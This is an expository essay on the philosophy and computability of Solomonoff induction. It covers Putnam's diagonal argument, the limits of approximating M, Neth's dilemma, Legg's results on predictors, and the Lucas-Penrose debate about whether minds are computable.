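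We can turn a weighted list of hypotheses into a machine by giving each hypothesis a set of input beginnings whose total probability equals its weight. For example, a hypothesis with a weight of 3/8 could get the beginnings 00, with probability 1/4, and 010, with probability 1/8. The machine then runs that hypothesis whenever its input starts with 00 or 010. To turn a machine back into a weighted list, we give each hypothesis a weight equal to the probability that random input selects it.

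In *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability* (2015), Sterkenburg showed that the input can come from any computable measure that gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability, not just from a fair coin. If the coin has a 70% chance of landing on 1, a program of ten 1s is almost 5,000 times as probable as a program of ten 0s, although both have the same length. But varying the universal machine still gives the same class of priors, as long as we exclude machines whose programs the input source could never produce. Sterkenburg calls the combined result a representation theorem because it gives several descriptions of the same objects.

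An agent can therefore use M without believing that anything like a random program produces its observations. For a suitable choice of machine and weights, the random-program and weighted-mixture descriptions of M give every string exactly the same probability, so no observation could favour one over the other. The agent can treat the random program as a convenient fiction and use the program's length to record how much weight it gives to one component of its belief.

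Someone who reads programs as components of belief has no reason to infer that a universe containing every computable universe is probable just because a short program could generate it. A very short program can run all other programs by taking turns between them, but its shortness means that it takes few bits to encode in the agent's prior. The program also doesn't predict the agent's observations by itself. It needs extra input specifying which of its countless histories to print, and that input generally takes about as many bits as describing the history directly.

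### The choice of machine

The saving of 80 bits assumed a machine on which the seasonal rule takes 40 bits to describe. On a machine with a built-in calendar, the rule might take 5 bits, and sharing it among three series would save only 10. If the rule took 1,000 bits, sharing it would save 2,000. Every universal machine allows reuse, but the choice of machine determines which rules have short descriptions.

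The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a similar problem in the 1950s. He called a thing "grue" if it is green and people examined it before a certain date, or if it is blue and they did not. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "Green" seems simpler to us because the definition of "grue" mentions a date. But in a language whose basic words were "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", the definition of "green" would mention the date instead. A universal machine could have either "green" and "blue" or "grue" and "bleen" among its basic instructions.

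Any universal machine can imitate any other if it has a translator. If the translator takes 500 bits, no program needs more than 500 extra bits on the new machine. When two machines have translators of this size in both directions, their priors can assign probabilities to a million-digit record that differ by a factor of up to about 2⁵⁰⁰, but this averages only about 1.0003 per digit. Sterkenburg points out that this average agreement is weaker than it sounds, because for any two of these priors there are sequences on which their predictions never converge.

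An agent unsure which machine to use could spread its belief over all of them. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) proves that this adds no new priors, because a weighted average of the machines' priors is itself the prior of a single universal machine. The agent's designer would also have to choose the weights. By the representation theorem, choosing a machine amounts to choosing a prior, so the designer can't avoid taking some view of which parts are basic.

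### Does simplicity make the predictions good?

Many of Solomonoff's defenders see M as a foundation for Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations, but Sterkenburg argues that simplicity contributes nothing to the proof that M predicts well. The proof requires dominance, which holds for any positive weights, even if they favour one 1,000-bit hypothesis over every 10-bit one. One can also describe the same priors without letting length determine the weights, by using a biased coin to supply the machine's input.

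Dominance doesn't require a universal machine with random input. If we remove from M the programs that never print a digit, only the probability of the empty string changes, so the new distribution still dominates every hypothesis. Yet no universal machine produces it, because every universal machine can simulate a machine that prints nothing. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* notes that the distributions with Solomonoff's dominance property form a strictly larger class than Solomonoff's priors.

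Any prior is limited in how far it can favour complexity, because its weights add up to at most 1 and so only a few hypotheses can have large ones. If a program can approximate the weights from below, the ith hypothesis on the list gets at most a constant times 2^(−K(i)), where K(i) is the Kolmogorov complexity of i. To give one very complex hypothesis a large weight, a designer has to build the information that picks it out into the prior, which makes the constant large. Some preference for short descriptions is therefore unavoidable, but it follows from how weights add up and gives no reason to think that the world is simple.

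Sterkenburg's objection therefore seems right about the long-run guarantee. But with limited data the size of the constant matters, and a bound of 70 bits is much better than one of 150. The agent gets the lower bound only if the three series share a rule. So the case for composition still depends on the world having a few regularities that recur in different places, which is a different assumption from computability.

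Physics gives this assumption some support. The wave equation describes both sound and light, and both gravity and the force between electric charges weaken with the square of the distance. A universe could reuse its laws like this and still have an uncomputable constant in one of them. Composing programs would help little if the universe were computable but consisted of a long list of unrelated facts.

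### When updating produces an uncomputable belief

Mixing, chaining, branching and transforming computable beliefs gives computable results under the conditions already described, but updating them on evidence may not. If the evidence is a finite record of binary digits, the updated probability is a ratio such as ξ(x1)/ξ(x), which a program can calculate if ξ is computable and ξ(x) is positive. But if the evidence is an exact real number, such as a length with infinitely many digits, its probability is usually zero and the ratio is 0/0. Mathematicians then define the updated belief in other ways, for example as a limit over smaller and smaller intervals around the number.

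This limit can be uncomputable. *Conditional probabilities and van Lambalgen theorem revisited* (2016) gives an example using an increasing list of fractions a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on. A program can print the list, but the list's limit α is uncomputable. In a slightly simplified version, a number X is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If X lies between 1/2 and 1, a second number Y is equally likely to be anywhere between a₁ and 1. If X lies between 1/4 and 1/2, the lower end for Y is a₂, and so on for each further halving. A program can compute the joint belief about X and Y to any precision, because X is very unlikely to fall in the later intervals. Yet as X approaches 0, the belief about Y approaches an even spread between α and 1, which no program can compute.

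In that example, the problem arises only at X = 0, a value the agent has no chance of observing. Ackerman and colleagues constructed a computable joint belief for which no program can do the updating even if it may fail on a set of observations with total probability zero. Their construction hides information about the halting problem in the evidence. A simpler version of the idea goes as follows:

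1. Choose program number n with probability 2⁻ⁿ.
2. Produce the binary digits of a number x by flipping fair coins, with one exception: if program n halts after exactly k steps, the kth digit is a 1 with probability 2/3.

The joint belief about n and x is computable, because calculating the odds for the first k digits requires running each program for only k steps. Suppose someone then learns all the digits of x and wants to know how probable each n is. If program n never halts, every digit was a fair flip. If it does halt, one digit came from the biased coin, which makes x either 4/3 or 2/3 times as probable as it would otherwise be. Comparing n with a program known to run forever therefore reveals whether program n halts, so anyone who could calculate the updated probabilities precisely enough could solve the halting problem.

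Ackerman and colleagues conclude that no general algorithm can update every computable belief, however much time it has. This holds even when the updated probabilities vary smoothly with the evidence, so jumps in the probabilities are not the cause.

They also explain why statisticians seldom run into this problem. Updating is computable when the data are discrete, as they are for an agent that reads binary digits. In the example with the biased digit, such an agent can find the exact odds after k digits by running each program for k steps. These odds approach the uncomputable answer as k grows, but the agent never needs that answer. Updating is also computable if there is a computable conditional density, which gives the relative probability of each measurement under each hypothesis. *An Application of Computable Distributions to the Semantics of Probabilistic Programs* (2018) applies this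 condition in a programming library that lets users update on a real-valued measurement when they supply a bounded, computable density.

Measurement error also helps, because updating on an instrument's reading is computable if the instrument adds independent random error with a bounded, computable density, even when updating on the exact quantity would not be. In the example, an error of about one part in a thousand blurs nearly everything after the tenth binary digit. Whether a program halts after a million steps then has almost no effect on the reading, and we can calculate how small the effect is without knowing whether the program halts.

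Updating can be computable but still impractical. A short program can quickly pick two large prime numbers at random and print their product. To update on the product, the agent has to work out which primes the program picked, and nobody knows a fast way to do that on an ordinary computer. Ackerman and colleagues mention the same difficulty for one-way functions in general, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Programs make it easy to express a belief about how causes lead to effects, but inferring a cause from its effect can take far more computation.

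## Can a reasoner that learns every computable pattern itself be computable?

An agent that uses M eventually learns every computable pattern, and its total log loss stays within a constant of any computable rival's. If all possible reasoners are computable, none of them can beat the agent by more than that constant. But then the agent isn't a possible reasoner, because no computable reasoner can learn every computable pattern. The philosopher Hilary Putnam published the argument for this in 1963, a year before Solomonoff published his theory.

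### Putnam's diagonal argument

Putnam was criticizing Rudolf Carnap, who wanted a formal rule for how strongly any evidence supports any hypothesis. Sterkenburg explains that Putnam set two conditions for such a rule. It should eventually detect every computable pattern, because a formal account of inductive reasoning should cover whatever people could find by reasoning. It should also be computable, because people need to be able to follow a method. Putnam proved that no rule meets both conditions.

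His original proof was rather complicated, but a simpler version shows how to construct a sequence that defeats any given computable predictor. Before each digit, we calculate the probability that the predictor gives to a 1. If that probability is below one half, the next digit is a 1. Otherwise, it is a 0. The predictor therefore never gives the actual digit a probability above one half. Yet the sequence is computable, because a program can produce it by running the predictor and applying this rule.

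Suppose the predictor is Laplace's rule, which gives a 1 the probability (s + 1)/(n + 2) after n digits, s of which were 1s. The first six steps are:

| Digits so far | Predicted probability of a 1 | Next digit | Probability the predictor gave that digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 01 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 010 | 2/5 | 1 | 2/5 |
| 0101 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 01010 | 3/7 | 1 | 3/7 |

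The digits alternate forever. A person would spot the pattern almost at once, but Laplace's rule uses only the counts of each digit, so its predictions never reflect the alternation. Its total loss is about 7.1 bits after six digits and grows by at least one bit with every digit that follows.

We could try to repair the predictor by giving the hypothesis "0 and 1 alternate, starting with 0" a weight of one half and Laplace's rule the other half. The repaired predictor initially gives a 1 a probability of 1/4, so the recipe begins with a 1. This refutes the alternation hypothesis and leaves only Laplace's rule. The recipe then continues with 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, so the whole sequence is 10 followed by endless repetitions of 01. The repaired predictor never learns this sequence. Adding it to the hypotheses would give another computable predictor, and the recipe would produce another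 sequence that the new predictor never learns.

A computable probability can have infinitely many decimal places, and a program that compares it with one half may run forever if the two are equal. The program can instead estimate the probability to within 0.01 and choose the digit that seems less likely. The predictor then gives each actual digit a probability of at most 0.51, so it still never learns the sequence.

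The regret bound implies that every computable agent leaves out some computable hypothesis. Suppose the agent gave a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to the sequence that the recipe produces against it. The bound would then limit its total loss on that sequence to 100 bits, but it would lose at least 101 bits over the first 101 digits. The same contradiction arises for any positive weight, so the weight must be zero. The mixture ξ leaves out no computable hypothesis, so it cannot be computable.

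Dai's guessing contest against M builds its sequence in nearly the same way, but that sequence is uncomputable, so M's failure to learn it doesn't violate any guarantee.

Putnam's argument is a problem for the defence based on universal optimality. That defence assumes that every method anyone could use is computable, and on that assumption nobody could use the agent's method. The regret bound remains true, but it describes how well an impossible reasoner would do. Reichenbach wanted to recommend a method to people who had predictions to make, and they could not use this one.

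### Solomonoff and Levin's way out

Computability theory has a standard way to avoid arguments like Putnam's. Suppose a program could list all the programs that take a whole number and always return a whole number. We could then write a new program that, given i, runs the ith program on the list with input i and adds 1 to the answer. The new program always returns a whole number, so it must be on the list, say at number 7. Its answer for 7 would then have to be one more than itself, which is impossible, so no program can produce such a list.

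The contradiction disappears if the list includes programs that sometimes run forever. The new program can then be number 7 on the list, and it never finishes when given the number 7. A program can print this longer list because it doesn't have to check which programs always return an answer.

Solomonoff and Levin's framework does the same with probabilities. It widens the class from computable measures to lower semicomputable semimeasures, which a program can list by listing the machines that produce them. M dominates all of these and is one of them. Putnam's construction does not work against M, because it requires knowing which of two continuations is less probable. The running totals give only lower bounds on these probabilities, and the smaller total may later overtake the larger.

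If we count lower semicomputable semimeasures as possible reasoners, M seems to be one that does nearly as well as all the others.

### Why predicting is harder than approximating M

Sterkenburg argues that the escape fails because an agent predicts with ratios of M's values. The probability that a 1 comes next is M(x1)/M(x), and a program can approximate both numbers from below but not their ratio. Suppose the running totals are 0.03 for x1 and 0.04 for x, so the estimated probability of a 1 is 0.75. The program then finds an input that prints x followed by a 0, which adds 0.02 to the total for x alone and lowers the estimate to 0.5. Later it finds inputs that print x followed by a 1, which add 0.04 to both totals and raise the estimate to 0.7. M's predictions are therefore limit computable, meaning that the estimates converge to the right value but can move in either direction as they do.

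No program can approximate the predictions from below. Leike and Hutter first proved this in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), and Sterkenburg has since given a simpler proof that resembles Putnam's.

Suppose that a program could approximate M's predictions from below. We could then build a sequence by adding 1s until the program shows that M gives another 1 a probability above one half, adding a 0, and repeating these steps forever. Each run of 1s must end, because a sequence that continued with 1s forever would be computable and M would learn it. The resulting sequence would be computable, so M would have to learn it. But M would fail to, because it would give each of the infinitely many 0s a probability below one half.

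Even if we widen the class again to include every limit-computable predictor, no predictor in it can learn every limit-computable sequence. Someone with a halting oracle could calculate a limit-computable probability to any precision by asking whether the program's estimates will ever again move by more than a given amount. They could then use Putnam's recipe to construct a sequence that a given limit-computable predictor never learns. That sequence is itself limit computable, so some other limit-computable predictor gets every digit right. The same argument applies at each higher level of computability, which mathematicians define using stronger oracles.

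Sterkenburg also considers how an agent would use a limit-computable predictor. The agent needs a forecast before the next digit arrives, so at some point it must stop calculating and use its current estimate. If a program can decide when to stop, the agent as a whole is computable and Putnam's argument applies to it. If no program can, it is misleading to say that a computable agent can make these predictions.

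Someone might still defend M as the best compromise between Putnam's conditions, since it learns every computable pattern and is close to being computable. Sterkenburg replies that if the conditions are requirements, M doesn't meet them, and we should conclude that there is no universal method of prediction. This seems right if we want a method that a computable reasoner could use, though M could still be useful as an ideal.

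### A mixture of exactly the computable measures

If we accept that the ideal agent is uncomputable, it is less clear why it should use M. Sterkenburg points out that a mixture of all the computable measures also learns every computable source. Its probabilities sum to one, with none reserved for the sequence ending, and the assumption behind it is easier to understand. The obvious reply is that M is closer to being computable.

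A construction from August 2026 weakens that reply. It yields a mixture of exactly the computable measures, and this mixture is limit computable, as M's predictions are. The construction has not been peer reviewed, but the argument is fairly short.

No program can decide which programs compute measures. Leike and Hutter studied a version of M without the programs that eventually stop printing, and proved that for some universal machines this version is not even limit computable. A program might print one more digit each time a search succeeds, so knowing whether it belongs in the mixture requires knowing whether infinitely many searches all succeed. The new construction avoids this problem by repairing faulty programs instead of removing them.

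The construction treats each program as an attempt to calculate a measure and runs it on an endless series of inputs, such as a request for the probability of the string 01 to within a hundredth. At stage t, it runs the program for t steps on each input and collects the outputs in order. It stops at the first input for which the program produces no output in time, or produces one inconsistent with the earlier outputs, for example by giving 00 and 01 more probability in total than 0. A fixed rule then picks a measure that fits the outputs collected so far.

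If the program computes a measure, it will eventually answer every question, and the measures picked at successive stages will approach the one it computes. If the program gets stuck or gives inconsistent answers, the construction collects only finitely many answers, so the measure it picks stops changing after some stage. That final measure is also computable, because a program could store the answers and apply the fixed rule to them.

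Every program on the list therefore ends up with a computable measure, and every computable measure appears at least once. The mixture is the sum of these measures, with the ith weighted by 2⁻ⁱ. To approximate it, one adds up the first t weighted measures as they stand at stage t. The estimates settle on the right values as t increases, but nobody can tell when, because a program that seems stuck may only be slow. The mixture is limit computable but not computable, so it does not conflict with Putnam's theorem.

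| Distribution | Probability of a string | Prediction of the next digit |
|---|---|---|
| M | Lower semicomputable | Limit computable |
| Normalized M | Limit computable | Limit computable |
| M without programs that stop printing | Not limit computable for some universal machines | Not limit computable for some universal machines |
| Mixture of repaired programs (not peer-reviewed) | Limit computable | Limit computable |

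Both M and the mixture of repaired programs do nearly as well as every computable predictor. M can fail to learn a simple copying pattern because it expects the sequence to end, a mistake that an agent using the new mixture never makes. But M competes with a larger class of predictors, and it has lower log loss than the new mixture on some infinite sequences. A program can also approximate M from below, but this matters less than it might seem because the agent needs predictions.

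If the construction is correct, it is hard to defend M as the canonical prior for an agent that considers only computable hypotheses. Such an agent could instead use a mixture of just those hypotheses, and its predictions would be no less computable than M's.

### Can an uncomputable ideal guide real reasoners?

Leike and Hutter hold that ideal models of learning are useless unless an ordinary computer can approximate them, so they require an ideal to be at least limit computable. M's predictions meet this requirement. A program that approximates them is an anytime algorithm, which means one can stop it at any point and take its current answer, which will be close to the right one if the program has run long enough. Solomonoff called his theory a "gold standard" for systems that learn from data. Sterkenburg compares this view with work in epistemology on norms that no real person could satisfy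 but people can approximate.

The usual way to approximate M is to limit the length and running time of the programs the agent considers. For any fixed universal machine, M is the limit of these bounded agents as the bounds increase, which counts substantially in M's favour. If we care only about the first million digits, some bounded agent's predictions are within 0.01 of M's on every sequence of that length. But no program can work out sufficient bounds for every number of digits. If one could, some computable predictor would always stay within 0.01 of M, and the sequence that defeats this predictor would defeat M too.

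Sterkenburg doubts that the advice to approximate M gives researchers much guidance. For any computable prediction method, one can choose a universal machine that imitates only that method within the chosen bounds, so every method counts as an approximation to M on some machine. Someone who has independent reasons to prefer a particular machine can rule most of these out, but then the guidance comes from those reasons and not from the advice to approximate M. The theory also gives no way to tell which approximations will predict well soon, and none of them has the guarantee that made M attractive. His objection shows that being close to M in this sense is no reason to prefer a method, though it does not show that M is a bad ideal.

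### Neth's dilemma

M depends on the choice of universal machine, and it is uncomputable. Its defenders' standard replies are that the choice of machine stops mattering in the long run, because agents with different machines almost surely come to agree, and that real reasoners can use computable approximations. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that these replies conflict, because the approximations need not come to agree.

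Agents that use M with different machines agree in the long run because their priors dominate one another, so none rules out anything that another considers possible. But by Putnam's argument, every computable agent gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and different agents can rule out different sequences. For a predictor that always assumes a fair coin, Putnam's recipe produces a sequence of all 0s. Laplace's rule learns this sequence, giving the next 0 a probability of 1001/1002 after a thousand 0s, but the fair-coin predictor gives every 0 a probability of one half.

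The disagreement can grow with evidence. Suppose one agent gives probability one half to a sequence being all 0s and one half to its being generated by a fair coin, while another is certain of the fair coin. After ten 0s, the first agent's probability that the sequence is all 0s is about 0.999, and it approaches 1 with more 0s, while the second agent's stays at zero. Neth cites a general theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart: if one agent gives positive probability to something that another rules out, the first must also give positive probability to the same data driving them towards maximal disagreement.

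If we accepted only approximations that rule out exactly the same things, they would come to agree. But they would all have to rule out some of the same computable sequences, and M was attractive because it ruled out none.

One of Neth's referees suggested that an agent might have M as its real prior and use approximations only to calculate and report its beliefs. Neth accepts that this would solve the problem, but doubts that a physical agent can have a prior it could never fully represent or act on. This doubt isn't decisive without an account of what it takes to have a prior. But if an agent's forecasts and choices always follow the approximation, it is hard to see what would make M its real prior.

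An agent that keeps improving its approximation as it goes along still faces the dilemma if a program determines the schedule of improvements. The agent and its schedule together form a single computable predictor, and Putnam's recipe produces a sequence that this predictor never learns.

### Powerful predictors must be complicated

M has a short definition, but Legg proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that no similarly short program predicts nearly as well, at least if the program has to learn every sequence up to a high level of complexity. Legg considers predictors that guess the next digit outright, and counts a sequence as learned if the predictor eventually stops making mistakes. The predictors have unlimited time and data.

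The proof bounds the length of a program that generates Putnam's sequence, which defeats a given predictor. Such a program only has to contain the predictor and a few instructions for reversing its guesses. If those instructions take 50 bits, a predictor with a 1,000-bit program fails on some sequence with a program of at most 1,050 bits. So a predictor that learns every sequence whose program has at most n bits needs a program of at least about n bits.

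Some predictors come close to this minimum. Suppose exactly h programs of up to n bits print digits forever. A predictor with h built in can run all programs of up to n bits until h of them have printed enough digits, and then predict with one that matches the data. For long enough sequences, only the h programs that never stop will have printed enough. Writing down h takes about n bits, and the predictor cannot get this information about which programs keep going from the sequence alone.

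Short predictors can still learn some very complex sequences. A predictor that always guesses 0 learns any sequence that ends in endless 0s, however complex its beginning. Legg also describes a short predictor that learns many more sequences. After n digits, it lists every program of up to n bits, runs each for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps, and predicts with the first one that matches all n digits. It learns every sequence for which some program prints the nth digit in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, for all large enough n. The method would still work with a much faster-growing computable function in place of 2ⁿ.

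The sequences that require complicated predictors are therefore extremely slow to compute, and people are unlikely ever to calculate one. This makes Putnam's theorem less discouraging than it first appears. But Legg's short predictor is also too slow to use. After 50 digits it has to carry out about 5 × 10³⁰ steps, which would take around 160,000 years on a computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps per second.

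Legg also proved that there is a limit to how powerful we can prove a particular predictor to be. For any consistent formal system that can express such claims, there is a level of complexity beyond which no proof can show that a particular predictor learns every sequence up to that level. Suppose there were such a proof for a level of a million bits. A short program could search through all proofs until it found one of this kind, then output the predictor. The program would need only the search instructions and the number one million, which takes about 20 bits. The predictor would therefore have a short description, contradicting the earlier theorem that its description must be about a million bits long. Legg estimates that the limit is around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of formal system and machine.

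Legg concludes that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. This follows if we want guarantees for every sequence up to a high level of complexity, but not if the predictors only need to learn sequences computable in a reasonable time. Mathematicians can prove useful things about such predictors.

### When computable Bayesians come to agree

A shared assumption stronger than computability can guarantee that two Bayesians will agree, but computability alone does not. In *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures*, Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025) prove exactly when computable agents will agree if they give every finite string a positive probability.

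Suppose Ann's prior is the computable measure ν and Ben's is the computable measure μ. Huttegger and colleagues count Ben's prior as close enough to Ann's if Ann expects his total log loss to exceed hers by no more than some fixed amount, however long the sequence gets. For example, if Ann is certain a coin is fair and Ben gives that hypothesis a weight of one half, his total loss can never exceed hers by more than one bit, so his prior is close enough.

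Their theorem also uses a definition of randomness that Per Martin-Löf proposed in 1966. A sequence is random for Ann if it passes every statistical test of a certain computable kind that she is sure it will pass. For a fair coin, the probability that a sequence begins with n 0s is 2⁻ⁿ. In one such test, a sequence fails if it begins with n 0s for every n, so only the sequence of all 0s fails. If Ann's prior is correct, the data will be random in this sense with probability 1.

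Huttegger and colleagues prove that a sequence is random for Ann if and only if her predictions converge with those of every computable agent whose prior is close enough to hers. More precisely, the Kullback-Leibler divergences between their predictions for the next digit must have a finite total over the whole sequence. This is a demanding standard. If the coin is fair, the predictions of Laplace's rule approach one half, but the expected divergence after n tosses is about 1/(2n). These terms add up to infinity, so Laplace's rule is not close enough to Ann's prior for the theorem to cover it. Huttegger and colleagues also prove a version for Schnorr randomness, which is weaker, in which Ann's limit on Ben's expected extra loss must also be a computable number.

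These results are about individual sequences, whereas Solomonoff's theorem guarantees only that M's predictions converge with probability 1. Huttegger and colleagues note that M fails to converge on some Martin-Löf random sequences, and that no known notion of randomness picks out exactly the sequences on which it succeeds.

They do not claim to have found a universal prior. Two agents whose priors are close enough already share substantive assumptions about the process they are observing, and the theorem does not establish whether those assumptions are true. But unlike the guarantees for M, it applies to agents whose predictions are computable.

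## Are all possible minds computable, and how could we know?

The regret bound covers every rival whose predictions a program can calculate. To conclude that no reasoner of any kind can beat the agent by more than a constant, we have to add that all reasoners are computable. People who cite the Church-Turing thesis for this premise often run together three claims:

- Whatever a person can work out by following explicit rules is computable.
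- Whatever a human brain does is computable.
- Whatever any possible mind does is computable.

The claim about explicit rules is the original Church-Turing thesis. It has by far the best support, but neither of the other claims follows from it.

### From rules to brains to all minds

Turing defended the claim about rules by considering the limits of a clerk who works with pencil and paper. The clerk can't use infinitely many symbols, because some would look too alike to tell apart. For the same reason, she can't rely on infinitely many states of mind, and she can take in only so many symbols at a glance. If "state of mind" seems too vague, she could stop after each step and leave a colleague written instructions for continuing, which would replace the state of mind. A finite table can therefore list what she does in every situation, and a Turing machine can follow the table.

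This argument works because the rules leave the clerk no discretion. A doctor who recognizes a disease at a glance isn't following instructions that she could write down, so the argument doesn't apply to her. Her brain may still work in a computable way, but that is a claim about biology and physics. If neurons did something uncomputable, that claim would be false, but the thesis about rules could still be true.

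Random noise in the brain is less of a problem. Suppose a forecaster's predictions depend partly on noise that has computable probabilities and is unrelated to the data. Averaging her probabilities over the possible noise gives a computable measure, which is on the agent's list. The log loss of this measure is never greater than her own loss averaged over the noise. The agent therefore does nearly as well as she can expect to, although she might beat it in a lucky run.

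Even if every human brain is computable, other minds might not be. Mathematicians can describe a mind that consults a halting oracle without contradicting themselves, and an agent that uses M is itself uncomputable. So if "possible" means only "free of contradiction", some possible minds are uncomputable. All the minds that the laws of nature allow might still be computable, but that claim is the physical Church-Turing thesis applied to minds.

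How much we need to assume depends on which rivals we want a guarantee against. For any method that people can write down and teach, the thesis about rules is enough. For the doctor, we need the claim about brains. For aliens and future machines, we need a claim about every mind that physics permits.

### The Lucas-Penrose argument

The best-known argument that human minds are not computable comes from the philosopher John Lucas, who published it in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose, who revived it in 1989. It relies on Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference that a program can apply, so a program can list everything the system proves. Gödel showed that if such a system is consistent and includes enough arithmetic, it cannot prove the statement that expresses its own consistency. Yet, as *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*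 (2025) puts the argument, people can intuit that many of these systems are consistent. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Suppose a program can list every statement of arithmetic that some mathematician could ever prove. Call the corresponding formal system F.
2. The mathematician trusts her own methods, so she can see that F is consistent.
3. By Gödel's theorem, F cannot prove that F is consistent.
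4. The mathematician can therefore prove something that F cannot, which contradicts the supposition.

F has to include everything the mathematician can prove. It isn't enough that people can go beyond some particular system. For example, Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent, and most mathematicians are sure that it is. But the usual axioms of set theory prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and a program can list the theorems of set theory too.

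The standard replies dispute step 2. One is that the mathematician may be inconsistent. Gottlob Frege spent years building a system of logic that seemed obviously correct to him, until Bertrand Russell pointed out a contradiction in a 1902 letter. Turing had already observed in 1947 that theorems like Gödel's limit machines that never make mistakes, and that a machine could be intelligent without being infallible. Step 2 fails if, for all she knows, the mathematician might be inconsistent. Critics therefore don't need to assume that human thought is inconsistent, although *Implications of Tarski's Undefinability Theorem on the Theory of Everything* (2024), which defends Lucas and Penrose, describes them as assuming this.

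She also may not know that F describes her. A program that lists everything she could prove might have billions of lines and look nothing like her own reasoning. She could be right to trust her own methods and still not know whether this program ever produces a contradiction. William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson formalized this point for an ideal reasoner who knows only truths, showing that it can consistently know that it is some machine but cannot know which one.

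Putnam gave another reply in 1960. If F is consistent, the sentence G constructed in Gödel's proof is true, but F cannot prove it. Given an unfamiliar system F, the mathematician can prove only that if F is consistent, then G is true. F can prove this too, because the reasoning behind Gödel's theorem uses only arithmetic. To get further than F, she would have to establish that F is consistent, and the argument contains no explanation of how she could do that.

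In 1962, C. H. Whiteley proposed the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence," which helps show the flaw in Lucas's argument. Everyone else can assert it consistently, but this doesn't mean they have mental powers that Lucas lacks.

Most logicians and philosophers who have written about the argument reject it, and recent work tends to mention it for completeness. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025), for example, summarizes it among related work on the limits of AI and adds that its own results are not meant to distinguish human reasoning from AI.

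Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, challenges the argument in a new way, by claiming that Peano arithmetic can establish its own consistency. Proofs are finite strings of symbols, so we can number them. Gödel's theorem is about the single statement "for all x, x is not the number of a proof of a contradiction". Artemov argues that this statement is stronger than consistency as the mathematician David Hilbert intended it. The axioms of arithmetic are also true of structures that contain infinitely large elements besides 0, 1, 2 and so on. In some of these, an infinitely large element counts as the number of a proof of a contradiction, although it corresponds to no real proof.

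Artemov therefore replaces the single statement with an infinite series of statements: 0 is not the number of such a proof, 1 is not, 2 is not, and so on. He describes a computable procedure that produces a proof of each statement, and Peano arithmetic can prove that the procedure always works. He concludes that this dismantles the Lucas-Penrose argument.

That conclusion seems too strong, because a much cruder recipe meets the same formal definition. Given a number n, the recipe checks whether proof number n ends in a contradiction. If it doesn't, the recipe writes out the check as a proof that it doesn't. If it does, the recipe proves the same statement from the contradiction, since everything follows from a contradiction. Peano arithmetic can prove that this recipe always works, and it could do so even if it were inconsistent. Artemov answers a similar worry by saying that the informal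 proof establishes consistency, and that formalizing it only confirms that it uses no outside assumptions. But then Lucas and Penrose can say that a person still has to find the informal proof convincing. The older replies weaken their argument more, and they don't depend on Artemov's result.

Suppose Lucas and Penrose were right, and the mathematician could tell whether any given formal system is consistent. She would then be a halting oracle. To find out whether a program ever halts, she could add the axiom "this program never halts" to basic arithmetic and check whether the new system is consistent. If the program does halt, she can prove that in arithmetic by going through its steps, so the new system is inconsistent. If it never halts, the new system is consistent. Her lead over the agent would grow very slowly on the halting printout, but by about one bit per digit on the sequence from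 Dai's guessing contest, where each digit is the one to which M assigns the lower probability.

None of the replies to Lucas and Penrose shows that brains are computable. They show only that Gödel's theorem doesn't rule it out.

### If physics is uncomputable, brains might be too

The defence based on universal optimality was supposed to avoid the question of whether the physical world is computable. But brains are part of the physical world. If nature includes uncomputable processes, brains might have evolved to use them, which would make some reasoners uncomputable. Someone who assumes that minds are computable has therefore already assumed something about physics. This objection is known as the computational circle. Penrose accepts uncomputability in both physics and minds, since he thinks that an undiscovered, uncomputable part of quantum gravity operates in brain cells.

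The defence is less circular than it first appears, because it needs only the physics of brains to be computable. Even if a computer near a rotating black hole could run for infinite time, that would not help a brain at body temperature. We also know much more about the chemistry of neurons than about the inside of a black hole, and nothing in that chemistry looks uncomputable.

A mind might still be uncomputable if it depends on quantities with infinitely many digits, such as the exact strength of a connection between two neurons. In 1994 Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed that an idealized neural network could use exact real numbers to compute things no Turing machine can, because a single number can store an endless table of answers in its digits. But Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved in 1998 that even a small amount of ordinary noise removes this power and makes such a network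 weaker than a Turing machine. In *Algorithmic idealism*, Müller (2024) relies on a similar intuition when he assumes that a finite amount of classical information could describe a person. He suggests that brains work too robustly to depend on extremely fine details, though he acknowledges that people still debate this.

Noise only rules out uncomputable answers hidden in distant digits, and would not stop a process that delivered them as clear, strong signals. We have no evidence that brains contain such a process, but our reasons for doubting it come from physics and biology, so the argument is still circular.

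Defenders can reply that it doesn't matter where an uncomputable process is located. Suppose Carol has an organ in her brain that gives her hunches no program could produce. We can treat the organ as part of her environment and the hunches as her observations. The rest of her mind is then computable, and an agent that sees the same hunches can learn to use them nearly as well as she does, just as it learns to trust a clairvoyant's announcements.

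This reply works, but it changes the contest. Suppose that Carol's organ gives her each digit of Ω just before it appears. If the agent receives these messages too, it keeps up with her. If only Carol receives them, her loss is zero while the agent loses about one bit per digit. So the agent can keep up with any mind whose uncomputable parts it can consult, which is a useful guarantee but a weaker one than keeping up with every mind.

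### Could anyone recognize an uncomputable mind?

A lifetime of behaviour is a finite record, so it can't settle whether a mind is computable, just as a record of flashes can't show that a crystal follows the halting sequence. But unlike a crystal, a mind can answer questions and explain itself.

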